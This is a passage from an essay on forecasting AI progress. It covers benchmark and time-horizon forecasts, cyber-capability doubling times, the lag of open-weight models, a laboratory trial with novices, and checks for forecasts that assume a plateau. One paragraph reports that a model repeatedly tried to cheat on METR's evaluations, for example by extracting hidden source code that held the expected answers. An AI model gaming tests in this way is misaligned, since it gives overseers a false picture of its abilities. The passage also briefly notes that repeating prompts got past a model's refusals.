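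The assumption that progress on MATH would slow was therefore correct for that year. The log-odds rose by 0.8. (The rules excluded systems that could run code, on the grounds that many competition problems become easy with a calculator. A paper published in August 2023 reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with code, a rise of 1.7 in log-odds, which is still well below the previous year's.)

Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each might add. When he checked the list in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), most of the sources had contributed roughly what he expected, though he had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data too. A forecaster who works this way can give a reason for expecting a slowdown, and others can later check that reason as well as the predicted score.

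On MMLU, Hypermind's forecasters again predicted scores that were far too low. When Steinhardt checked, their median for 2023 was 72.5%, although he calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored far above the range they had considered likely. One participant suspected that Hypermind had anchored less informed forecasters by displaying the current record next to the question.

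### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good forecasting records, and specialists in various risks. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. By 2025 the Institute could score 38 of the questions.

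The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of the four AI questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row refers to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as one did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
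|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On MATH, the AI specialists' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, according to Steinhardt. Reaching that from Minerva's 50.3% would take a rise of about 0.7 in log-odds per year over two years, compared with 2.6 in the year before. The specialists therefore expected a slowdown, and they were about right about its size in the first of those two years. They gave the eventual score a low probability because it was still far above Minerva's, and perhaps also because their ranges were too narrow.

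The superforecasters' first answers were much worse. In the opening round, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, which reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Some may have run out of time to look for the latest result. They raised their forecasts in the final round.

Metaculus users also expected AI to take longer to win a math Olympiad medal than it did. After the surprising MATH results in 2022, their forecast moved from ten years away to seven, according to a comment on Steinhardt's first review, but AI won the medal in three.

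Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

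The Institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so it only weakly supports extrapolating AI scores.

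### Forecasts for 2025, including some that were too fast

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the results. The last two columns of the table convert both into gains in log-odds.

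| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect largely because of timing. When the survey opened, the record score was 2%. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The overall median was accurate only because later respondents gave higher forecasts.

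On SWE-bench Verified, reasoning about S-curves contributed to a forecast that was too high. Some respondents argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, so they expected the test to be close to saturation within a year. They may have been right about the shape, but they could not infer from it how long the rise would take. On Cybench, some respondents relied on an impression that the test was hard instead of extrapolating. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores in cybersecurity.

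The survey also asked about revenue, which has no upper limit. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Growth also sped up, to about 4.8-fold in the year, while many respondents had extrapolated the two- or threefold growth they considered normal.

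*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred on two measures. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that it predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the record was 75%. The record was about 64% when the scenario was published, so the log-odds of the score rose by about 0.5 instead of the predicted 1.2. One commenter also read the scenario's chart as predicting that AI systems would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the longest tasks at which any system had an 80% success rate were still only 1.5 hours long.

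Older forecasts on Metaculus may have leaned the same way. A 2023 review of its AI questions, listed under Open Philanthropy, cites an analysis of 64 questions resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Those questions predate the large jumps on MATH and MMLU.

### LiveCodeBench Pro in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a regularly updated set of programming contest problems. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

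This forecast did assume a slowdown. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's post, the leading systems had each solved one of the 15 problems when the question was written. The forecast rises from that level to 14% in about a year, a gain of 0.8 in log-odds, and then to 33% over the next four years, a gain of 1.1, or less than 0.3 a year. The 100% limit can't explain the difference, because 33% is far below it.

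Growth before the survey gives no useful comparison because *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the 2025 paper that introduced the test, found that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is least reliable in this situation. He thinks it works better for tasks that AI systems can already do to some extent. For tasks they can't do at all, he would estimate how difficult the task is and what computing power, data and algorithms it requires.

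The result was also less dramatic than it looks, because it rests on only 15 problems. A score of 33% means five solved, and 14% means about two. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval around GPT-5.2's score would run from 12% to 62%. The same reader pointed out that the four previous leaders had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had. Still, the median expert had expected a score of 33% to take five years, and the Institute concludes that the panel is probably underestimating progress substantially.

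### The panel's forecast of time horizons

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The table compares the median answers, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), with the horizons that constant growth would produce at each of the three doubling times METR had calculated for 50% horizons.

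| Forecast | End of 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 255 days |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| Trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours | 196 days |
| Trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours | 131 days |
| Trend since 2024 | 10.9 hours | 89 days |

Experts and superforecasters expected growth slightly slower than the long-run trend and much slower than the recent one. It is less clear whether they expected the 80% horizon itself to grow more slowly. tdo gives GPT-5's 80% horizon in August 2025 as 25 minutes, and growth from there to 1.5 hours implies a doubling time of about 139 days. But the 25-minute figure comes from METR's old task suite. If the new suite raised it by 55%, as it did GPT-5's 50% horizon, the doubling time becomes about 210 days. That is almost exactly what the panel projected, so in that case the panel expected growth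 to continue at a constant rate in 2026.

The panel's answers for later years imply slower growth. The median expert gave even odds that a system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, which amounts to a median forecast of eight hours for that year. Rising from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in mid-2030 implies a doubling time of nearly three years, about five times as long as the same experts expected for 2026. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 15 months, and the public's was 2037. Panel members may not have noticed this implication, because the Institute asked for a value in one question and a date in the other.

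On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by the end of December. Part of the surprise came from a delay in measurement, because the system already existed when the survey opened. The panel started from an out-of-date value, much like the superforecasters who answered before they had heard of Minerva.

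The forecasts are harder to score against later measurements. METR (2026) found in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. The panel could look far too cautious under a generous count but about right under a strict one.

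The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence can't be scored yet, and they don't show that the forecasters assumed a slowdown. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. The Institute's definition requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A forecaster can expect test scores to keep rising quickly and still choose a late date if they think the tests leave out much of what those jobs involve. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but they were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

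## Projecting harm from AI when capability is assumed to plateau

Forecasts that underestimate AI capability can do harm because governments and companies use them to decide when to replace old computer systems, hire security staff or restrict access to a model. Assuming a plateau changes their estimates of when a dangerous capability will arrive, how long they have to prepare for it and how many people will have it.

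Cyberattacks are the best-measured case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published successive estimates of how fast these models are getting better at carrying out such attacks.

### From a ceiling to a date

Suppose AI systems can carry out attacks that would take a human expert one hour, and serious damage requires attacks that would take eight. Getting from one hour to eight takes three doublings, which is 24 months if the length doubles every 8 months, about 14 months if it doubles every 4.7, and 12 months if it doubles every 4. If the ability levels off at seven hours, AI systems never become able to carry out the attacks that cause serious damage.

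The table shows how much an assumed ceiling can change the date. Each row is a logistic curve that is at one hour today and growing at a rate that would double it in 4.7 months if it continued.

| Ceiling | Months until eight-hour attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 14.1 |
| 100 hours | 14.5 |
| 16 hours | 17.2 |
| 10 hours | 21.9 |
| 8.5 hours | 28.6 |
| 7 hours | never |

Assuming that AI capability will plateau just above the threshold for harm can double the projected time to reach that threshold, while assuming a much higher plateau hardly changes the projection. Today's data would barely distinguish these curves, so if a planner assumes a low plateau without independent evidence for it, the projected date mostly reflects that assumption.

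### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI gives models self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It calculates an 80% time horizon from the models' success rates, much as METR does. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) so that results stay comparable over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

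In November 2025 AISI estimated that autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. If capability was three doublings below a threshold in November, the revision would have moved the expected date of reaching it from November 2027 to January 2027. A planner who expected in November to have 24 months to prepare would have expected only 11 in February.

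Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. A trend that starts at Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes and doubles every 4.7 months would reach about 40 minutes by early April 2026. AISI's trend line would be somewhat higher, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

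These estimates are rough because there are only six long tasks, and the longest takes only 12 hours. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. However, the February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

Other measurements give similar doubling times. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI reports METR's figure for software tasks as 4.2 months.

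None of AISI's estimates assumed a plateau. Its estimated doubling time of 8 months implied a constant growth rate, which was still too slow, so adding a ceiling would have made the forecast even less accurate.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI does not appear to have published a newer doubling time, but in December 2026 it reported results from a much harder test. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish. No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, a weakly defended range with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, until Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

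AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that his staff had expected the cyber range "to hold for a lot longer". According to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*, Britain's AI minister said no model was originally expected to pass until 2027. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly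 during 2026 and progress still exceeded them.

A model can go from failing every attempt at a task to succeeding every time without an equally sudden change in ability. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one, a 90% success rate per step gives it a 3% chance of completing the whole attack. That chance rises to 52% at 98% per step and to 85% at 99.5%. A planner who waits for the first complete attack before preparing may therefore get very little warning. Counting completed steps, as AISI does on The Last Ones, shows progress earlier.

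AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI's statement is a fair summary of the data, but weak evidence that growth will continue.

The test was also easier than a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The small network had automated protection but no security team watching it, AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models start with more access than intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

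### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI rates its models' cyber capability against its own thresholds. In February 2026, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated a model as "High" for the first time, as a precaution. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model.

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when told only the goal. AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with that rating. The security company Irregular had been more cautious in September, when its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

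If capability doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in 7 months. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, the factor is 2.8, and if it is 4 months, the factor is 3.4. Two thresholds that sound far apart may therefore be separated by fewer than two doublings. This comparison is rough because the dates are those of a company's decisions, and OpenAI does not define its thresholds by task length.

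The interval between the High and Critical ratings matters more to anyone who has to prepare. An organisation that waited for the High rating before starting a one-year security programme would have finished it about five months after the Critical rating.

### When more people get the capability

The developer of the best model can limit who uses it and how, by monitoring users, refusing requests and closing accounts. Those controls mostly disappear with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The delay before open-weight models catch up with the best model gives defenders more time.

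AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the lag between open-weight and closed models has shortened. Open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like closed models that were 4 to 7 months older.

Adding the newer delay to the earlier example gives these dates for a capability three doublings away:

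| Doubling time | Best closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 28 to 31 months |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 18 to 21 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 16 to 19 months |

A defence programme that takes 18 months would be ready six months early in the first row. In the second row, it would be four months late for the best closed models but just in time for open-weight ones.

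Open-weight models can trail the best models by fewer months without having come closer in ability. If task length doubles every 8 months, a delay of 6 to 10 months is a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in task length. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a delay of 4 to 7 months is a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. The delay may have shortened only because the best models were improving faster.

Price also affects how many people can attempt an attack. A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could buy 11 runs with Opus 4.5, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far in each run.

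The capability can therefore keep spreading even if the best models stop improving. If progress had ended with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and the delay stayed the same, open-weight models would reach its level between January and April 2027, though AISI warns that they may not repeat the latest jumps so quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, also thinks open-weight models are likely to catch up in 2027, according to CursDeGuvernare. A projection of harm that levels off on the same date as frontier capability leaves out this catch-up period.

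### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Harm can also lag far behind capability. By mid-2025, AI models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, which raised fears that they could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help novices in a real laboratory.

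The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

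Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and they usually got further through each procedure before failing.

Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% would complete the sequence with AI and 12% without. Both figures were far too high, but the trial provides weaker evidence about their ratio of 2.25. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The predicted ratio is just inside that range.

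The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and better models might correct these errors. A lack of manual skill is a different kind of obstacle, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

Harm from AI can level off while capability keeps growing. If a novice has a 20% chance of planning an experiment correctly and a 10% chance of carrying it out, the overall chance of success is 2%. An AI model that raises the chance of correct planning to 80% raises the overall chance to 8%. Even perfect planning could raise it only to 10%, until something else improves the novice's lab work.

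AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But writing a plan is only part of recovering a virus.

The trial ended in August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models. Anyone who uses its result to estimate today's risk is assuming that nothing relevant has improved since then, which is also a plateau assumption. It is easy to miss because the result comes from a careful experiment. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

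### Safeguards and incident counts

Safeguards can hold down harm while capability grows. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts to obtain forbidden cyber assistance in the company's own test set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Persistent attackers reduce this advantage. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account after the first few, but it can't do that when the attacker has downloaded the model. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the task.

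Counting actual incidents has its own problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that cases of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and similar crimes are well documented, but systematic data on how common they are remain limited. Incident counts also depend on how many victims come forward, whether investigators recognise that AI was involved, and whether journalists still find such cases newsworthy.

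Reporting delays can make a rising number of incidents look flat. Suppose incidents double from 400 last year to 800 this year, and half of each year's incidents are not reported until the following year. At the end of this year, the records contain all 400 of last year's incidents and only 400 of this year's, so the count looks flat. Changes in reporting can also create the appearance of growth. If incidents stay at 1,000 a year but the share reported rises from 10% to 30%, the recorded count triples.

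A shift to open-weight models could distort the figures further. Much of the evidence that attackers use AI comes from AI companies examining activity on their own systems. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers do not appear in those records. The companies could then report less misuse while total misuse increased.

### Plateaus in official scenarios

Bengio and colleagues treat a plateau as one possibility among several. Their report, written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, considers it plausible that progress will slow or stop by 2030, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. It includes four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries:

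| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks of several hours quickly but unreliably, with much human help | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants but learn new skills poorly | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computing power of chips |
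| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing |

The OECD gives reasons for each scenario. For example, progress might stall because investment drops, larger models bring diminishing returns, or nobody finds a major new method. These reasons are more useful than a ceiling given without explanation because readers can check them each year. But the report doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so a planner can't tell how much to spend on each. Readers can also mistake a middle scenario for the forecast, as they can with the IEA's solar scenarios.

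Even the OECD's "progress continues" scenario may now imply a slowdown in one measure, METR's time horizon. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. METR's old doubling time of seven months would take the time horizon from the 2.5 hours that the report gives for 2025 to 167 hours around the middle of 2029, which fits the scenario well. But METR had already measured at least 16 hours by spring 2026, and growing from there to 167 hours by mid-2030 would mean a doubling time of about 15 months. The comparison is loose, because the OECD describes professional work with real people, which METR's tasks do not involve.

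AISI cautions that its fitted trend "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law" and does not say when models will reach any particular threshold. A government department still has to choose a date for its budget, and without a stated forecast it may assume that next year's models will resemble this year's.

### The costs of preparing too late and too early

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society unprotected.

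A simple rule shows what the choice depends on. Let C be the cost of preparing now, L the loss if the capability arrives and nobody has prepared, e the share of that loss which preparation would prevent, and p the probability that the capability arrives before a later start could be finished. Preparing now is worthwhile on average if

p × e × L > C

Suppose a company would lose £200 million if AI capability kept growing, and could prevent half of that loss by spending £10 million on defences. It should spend the money if the probability of continued growth is above 10%, so even someone 85% confident of a plateau would have reason to prepare. If the defences prevented only a tenth of the loss, the probability would have to exceed 50%.

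A weakness of the rule is that nobody knows L well, and a large enough guess justifies almost any precaution. The cost C is also easy to understate, because it includes whatever else the money could have bought and the benefits people lose when access to a useful model is restricted.

Early data rarely show where growth will level off, which weakens the case for waiting another year to collect more. A planner can learn more from direct tests of the remaining obstacles, such as repeating the biology trial with current models or running a version of Zero Energy with a security team defending it. AISI has said it plans to add active defences to its tests.

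The forecast matters more for some defensive measures than for others. If the dangerous capability is 12 to 24 months away and replacing old systems takes 18 months, the work should have begun six months ago on the fastest estimate but can wait six months on the slowest. Disconnecting an unneeded service from the internet takes days, so the exact date hardly affects when to do it.

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh recommended mostly measures of the second kind, including passkeys, tested backups and better protection for administrators' accounts. He also wanted organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any systems they cannot patch or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he acknowledged none of this advice was new. These defences also work against human attackers,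 so paying for them would largely be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving.

Restricting open-weight models is a harder decision because they let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and do safety research that requires access to its parameters. Delaying a release by six months deprives users of those benefits for that time. But the developer can end the delay at any time if the feared capability fails to appear, whereas nobody can recall the parameters once they are public.

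## What the cases share, and how to check a forecast that flattens

In the last two cases in the table, forecasters expected nothing to flatten.

| Case | Expected to flatten | Reason | Revisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS in the United States, 1990 | Yearly cases, from a peak in 1988 | Epidemics follow a bell curve | A single forecast | Peak in 1993, 3.6 times as high |
| COVID-19 deaths in the United States, 2020 | Total deaths, by June | Bell curve, with strict distancing until the end of May | From 81,000 down to 60,000, then up to 134,000 | 156,668 by 4 August, and still rising |
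| Solar power, 2002 to 2016 | Yearly installations | Existing policies, high costs | New starting level each time, same flat trend | Growth to 634 GW in 2025, with a fall likely in 2026 |
| South Korea's birth rate, 2010 to 2019 | The decline, followed by a rise | Recoveries in other countries | Lower starting level each time, recovery kept | Decline until 2023, then a rise |
| Record life expectancy, from 1928 | The level | Limits to human life | Higher limits as the record rose | Limits passed within five years on average, though gains have slowed in rich countries |
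| AI time horizons, February 2026 | The level, near 200 minutes | Good fit of an S-curve | A single fit | At least 16 hours by spring 2026 |
| Hard programming problems, late 2025 | Growth in AI scores after 2026 | None published | A single survey | Median forecast for 2030 reached soon after the survey |
| Ebola in Liberia, 2014 | Nothing | No change in response or behaviour | A single projection | 8,012 cases by late December, against 226,000 projected |
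| AI cyber capability, November 2025 | Nothing | Recent doubling time of 8 months | Doubling time cut to 4.7 months | Newer models exceeded both trends |

Most of the failed plateau forecasts put the point where growth slows or stops very close to the latest data. The AIDS forecasters had figures up to 1987 and expected the peak in 1988. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point for AI time horizons five months before the release of the newest system in their data. The IEA started each flat forecast at the level of installations the world had just reached.

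Curve fitting tends to place the inflection point too early. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. The estimated inflection point stayed near the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so early estimates of the ceiling often drift towards twice the present level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply while the quantity is still small. They cite Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who forecast in July 2020 that COVID-19 would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections worldwide. A year later the count was at least ten times as high.

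The cases differ most in where the limit came from. Engineers can calculate the heat limit on an aircraft from physics, and demographers can count the babies who still die each year, so neither needs the trend to estimate the limit. But the bell curves for AIDS and COVID-19 contained a peak before anyone entered any data. The UN's long-run birth rate is an intermediate case, because the UN measured it, but in other countries.

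The cases also differ in who wants the growth to continue. People fight an epidemic harder as it grows, while companies that make solar panels or AI models profit from growth and look for ways around whatever slows it. This is some reason to expect epidemics to flatten earlier than technologies, though it doesn't show when either will flatten.

### Seven checks

The first step in checking a forecast is to state which meaning of levelling off it assumes and write down the growth rate it implies for its final year. The IEA's forecast of flat yearly solar installations, for example, implied that total capacity would keep growing.

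The next check is to plot the growth rate against the level the quantity had reached. On a logistic curve, the points lie on a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling. If growth was 19% a year at a level of 10, 18% at 20 and 16% at 40, the line reaches zero at 200. If the last rate is wrong by one percentage point, the best-fitting line reaches zero at about 150 or 300 instead. In the revised AIDS counts, growth was slowing by 1987 but was still 50% a year, far from zero.

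If the points do not slope downwards, the data contain no evidence of a ceiling, but there may still be one. Sandberg and colleagues give an example of an S-curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, so nobody could estimate the ceiling from data before that point, even if the data were perfect.

The third check is to name the limit that will take effect first and estimate it from evidence outside the series. In 1990, surveys of HIV infection showed that the bell curve's total for AIDS cases was much too low. Knowing a real limit can still be useless for predicting when growth will level off. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. *Sigmoids behaving badly* describes a steady stream of later forecasts that put the peak just ahead while production kept rising. Oil is finite, but how much of it is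 worth extracting depends on prices and technology. Liberia's population was also a real limit on Ebola, but the epidemic stopped far below it.

Outside evidence about the growth rate can also help, though perhaps less than a simulation by Sandberg and colleagues suggests. They drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. But they assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, so their estimate would have been exactly 1 even with no data.

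The fourth check is to refit the curve with several fixed ceilings and report every forecast that fits almost as well as the best one. The forecaster might try ceilings of 2, 10 and 100 times the latest value, fitting the other parameters each time, and drop a ceiling only if its curve misses the data by clearly more than measurement error could explain. For a quantity now growing by 20% a year, these three ceilings imply growth over ten years by factors of 1.9, 4.6 and 6.0. Ge and colleagues fitted a single ceiling to AI time horizons, although METR's estimates were too uncertain to identify one. Theodore Modis, a specialist in S-curves whom Sandberg and colleagues cite, recommends making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling. Choosing the highest corrects for the usual bias towards low ceilings, but the result is no longer a neutral estimate.

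Even a range of ceilings is too narrow if the curve has the wrong shape. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population with a small group and a large one. The epidemics differed in the groups' immunity and incubation periods, but their case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged widely. Sales of new products can follow the same pattern, because the first buyers may have little in common with later ones.

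The fifth check is to backtest the method against the constant-growth benchmark, using only the data that forecasters had at each earlier date. It helps to measure errors as factors rather than percentages. For total solar capacity in 2025, a flat projection of installations from 2015 was 77% too low, while continued growth at the long-run average rate was 180% too high. The flat projection looks much better in percentages, but it was too low by a factor of 4.4, while the growth projection was too high by a factor of 2.8. The benchmark is not always more accurate, as the AIDS counts showed.

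A backtest also has to include the part of the curve that matters. For IHME in April 2020, that was the long decline, which hardly any places had been through yet.

The sixth check is to look through earlier editions for revisions that all go in one direction, as with the IEA's solar projections. If forecasters are using all their information, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If up and down are equally likely, five revisions in a row will all go the same way only one time in 16. Such a run is better evidence than a run of errors, because one surprise can cause errors in several forecasts that cover the same years, while each revision should reflect only what forecasters have learned since the last one. A forecaster who finds such a run should either shift the new forecast in the same direction or explain why the pattern has ended.

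Finally, forecasters who predict a plateau should state in advance which observation would refute it, allowing for measurement error. For the S-curve fitted to AI time horizons, a workable condition would have been two systems whose entire uncertainty intervals lay above the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 alone did not meet that condition. Forecasters who expect continued growth should do the same. For example, a year without a new record would be strong evidence against a doubling time of four months.

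### The age of a trend

For many trends, nobody can name the limit, let alone estimate it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes that in such cases we should, by default, expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. This rule is called Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians talked about how long careers last.

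The astrophysicist Gott gave the best-known derivation in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He had thought of it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's life, there was a 50% chance that it came in the middle half. In that case, the Wall would stand for between two years and eight months and 24 years more. It fell 20 years after his visit.

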